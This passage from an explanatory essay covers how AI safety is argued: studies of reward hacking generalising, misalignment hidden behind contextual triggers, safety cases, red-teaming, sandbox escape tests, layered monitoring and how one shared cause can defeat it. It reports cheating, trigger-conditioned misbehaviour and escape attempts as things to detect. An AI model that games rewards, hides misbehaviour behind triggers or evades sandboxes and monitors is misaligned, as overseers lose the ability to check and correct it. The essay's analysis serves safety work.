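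The documents could influence later behaviour when they created a new association. In another experiment, the documents described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, and models that then learned to cheat gave more consequentialist answers to ethical questions. Jose and Stastny suggest that it is harder to break an association that a model already has, such as one between cheating and bad character. They tested only one model and one training environment, and a larger or better set of documents might have broken the existing association.

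The replications support the claim that reward hacking sometimes generalises, to a degree that varies greatly with the model, the training and the test. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, makes the stronger claim that it is highly generalisable. Studies that find no effect are also less likely to be published. Even so, evidence that a model cheated in training is a good reason to test it well beyond the tasks on which it cheated.

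Those tests should include settings that resemble training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment behind contextual triggers. If a trigger appears in 1 percent of real uses but in none of the tests, a model can pass every test after a remedy and still misbehave in that 1 percent.

### Safety cases

No single kind of evidence supports every premise behind a claim of safety, so someone has to explain how the different kinds together support the claim. In aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries, companies do this with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

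A safety case starts with a claim that is specific enough to be wrong. For the courier robot, it might be that the robot is acceptably safe to carry medicines between the pharmacy and six named wards until the next annual review. The argument breaks this into smaller claims and explains why they are enough together. Each smaller claim then needs its own evidence:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Premise it supports |
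|---|---|---|
| The written rules include every limit that matters | Review by nurses, infection-control staff and a fire inspector | Constraint |
| The planner obeys the rule about the sterile corridor | Proof using the floor plan | Constraint, for this rule only |
| The floor plan is accurate | Survey by someone who did not design the robot | Prediction |
| Collisions happen on fewer than 1 in 1,000 trips | 3,000 clean trips, sampled from ordinary use | Prediction, and transfer to similar conditions |
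| The robot will remain safe in a crowded January | Trials in crowded corridors, and staff who can stop the robot | Transfer |

This claim of safety does not require evidence for ranking or search, so the table includes none. If the hospital also claims that the robot makes good use of its budget, it needs evidence for ranking, such as a count of the patients who get their medicines on time. It also needs evidence for search if it claims that no better robot or route exists.

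Red-teaming means trying to break a system on purpose. A failed attempt is evidence of safety only if the attackers would probably have found a weakness if there was one. One way to check this is to hide 20 known weaknesses in a copy of the system. If the attackers find 18 of them, their failure to find others is much better evidence of safety than if they find only five, although an unknown weakness may be harder to find than the planted ones.

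OpenAI argues in its September guidelines that developers should prepare structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult. The guidelines cover training but, as The Indian Express notes, not the use of the finished model inside or outside the company.

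The proposed evidence mostly concerns three of the premises. Reviewing training tasks for flaws that reward cheating supports the ranking premise. Attacking the sandbox supports the prediction that it will contain the model. Tracking whether models recognise when they are being tested helps show whether good behaviour in tests will carry over to real use. Live monitoring can limit the harm when a premise fails, but it does not establish any premise in advance.

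The guidelines are also meant to keep the people who build a model from being the only judges of its safety. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that someone from another team must look for flaws in the safety argument, estimate the risk independently, and write a dissenting report. The training team must respond, and the case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. All of these people work for OpenAI, so the process protects better against one team's blind spots than against pressures on the whole company.

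A safety case can also stop being valid after it is approved. If someone discovers a new weakness in the sandbox, evidence from earlier attacks no longer shows that the sandbox can contain the model. 卜 reports that OpenAI's guidelines require a plan for pausing all affected runs when a new problem might invalidate the case. Monitoring should also pause a run automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time.

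By November 2026, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to escape the sandbox. It relies on four layers of protection so that if one fails, the others can prevent or limit harm.

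Several layers are much safer than one only if they fail for different reasons. If each of four layers misses one dangerous action in ten, and the misses are independent, only one in 10,000 will get past all four. But a single cause can defeat every layer, such as a stolen password that opens the sandbox and turns off the monitors. If that happens on one occasion in 100, the chance that all four fail is about 1 in 100, however well each performs the rest of the time. A safety case should therefore include evidence about shared causes of failure as well as a test of each layer.

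In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thinks that OpenAI's September proposals would be a great improvement if the company carried them out fully. He doubts that even all of them together would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and he worries about relying on a list of known risks. This is his judgement, not a measurement, but he points to a real gap, because checks for every known risk can still miss an unknown one.

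thezvi also wants an attempt at serious misbehaviour to count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it or the model abandons it. This would give investigators much more evidence. If the safeguards block 99 attempts in 100, a model that makes 50 attempts will most likely have no successful ones. A record of successes alone would then look clean, while a record of attempts would contain 50 warnings.
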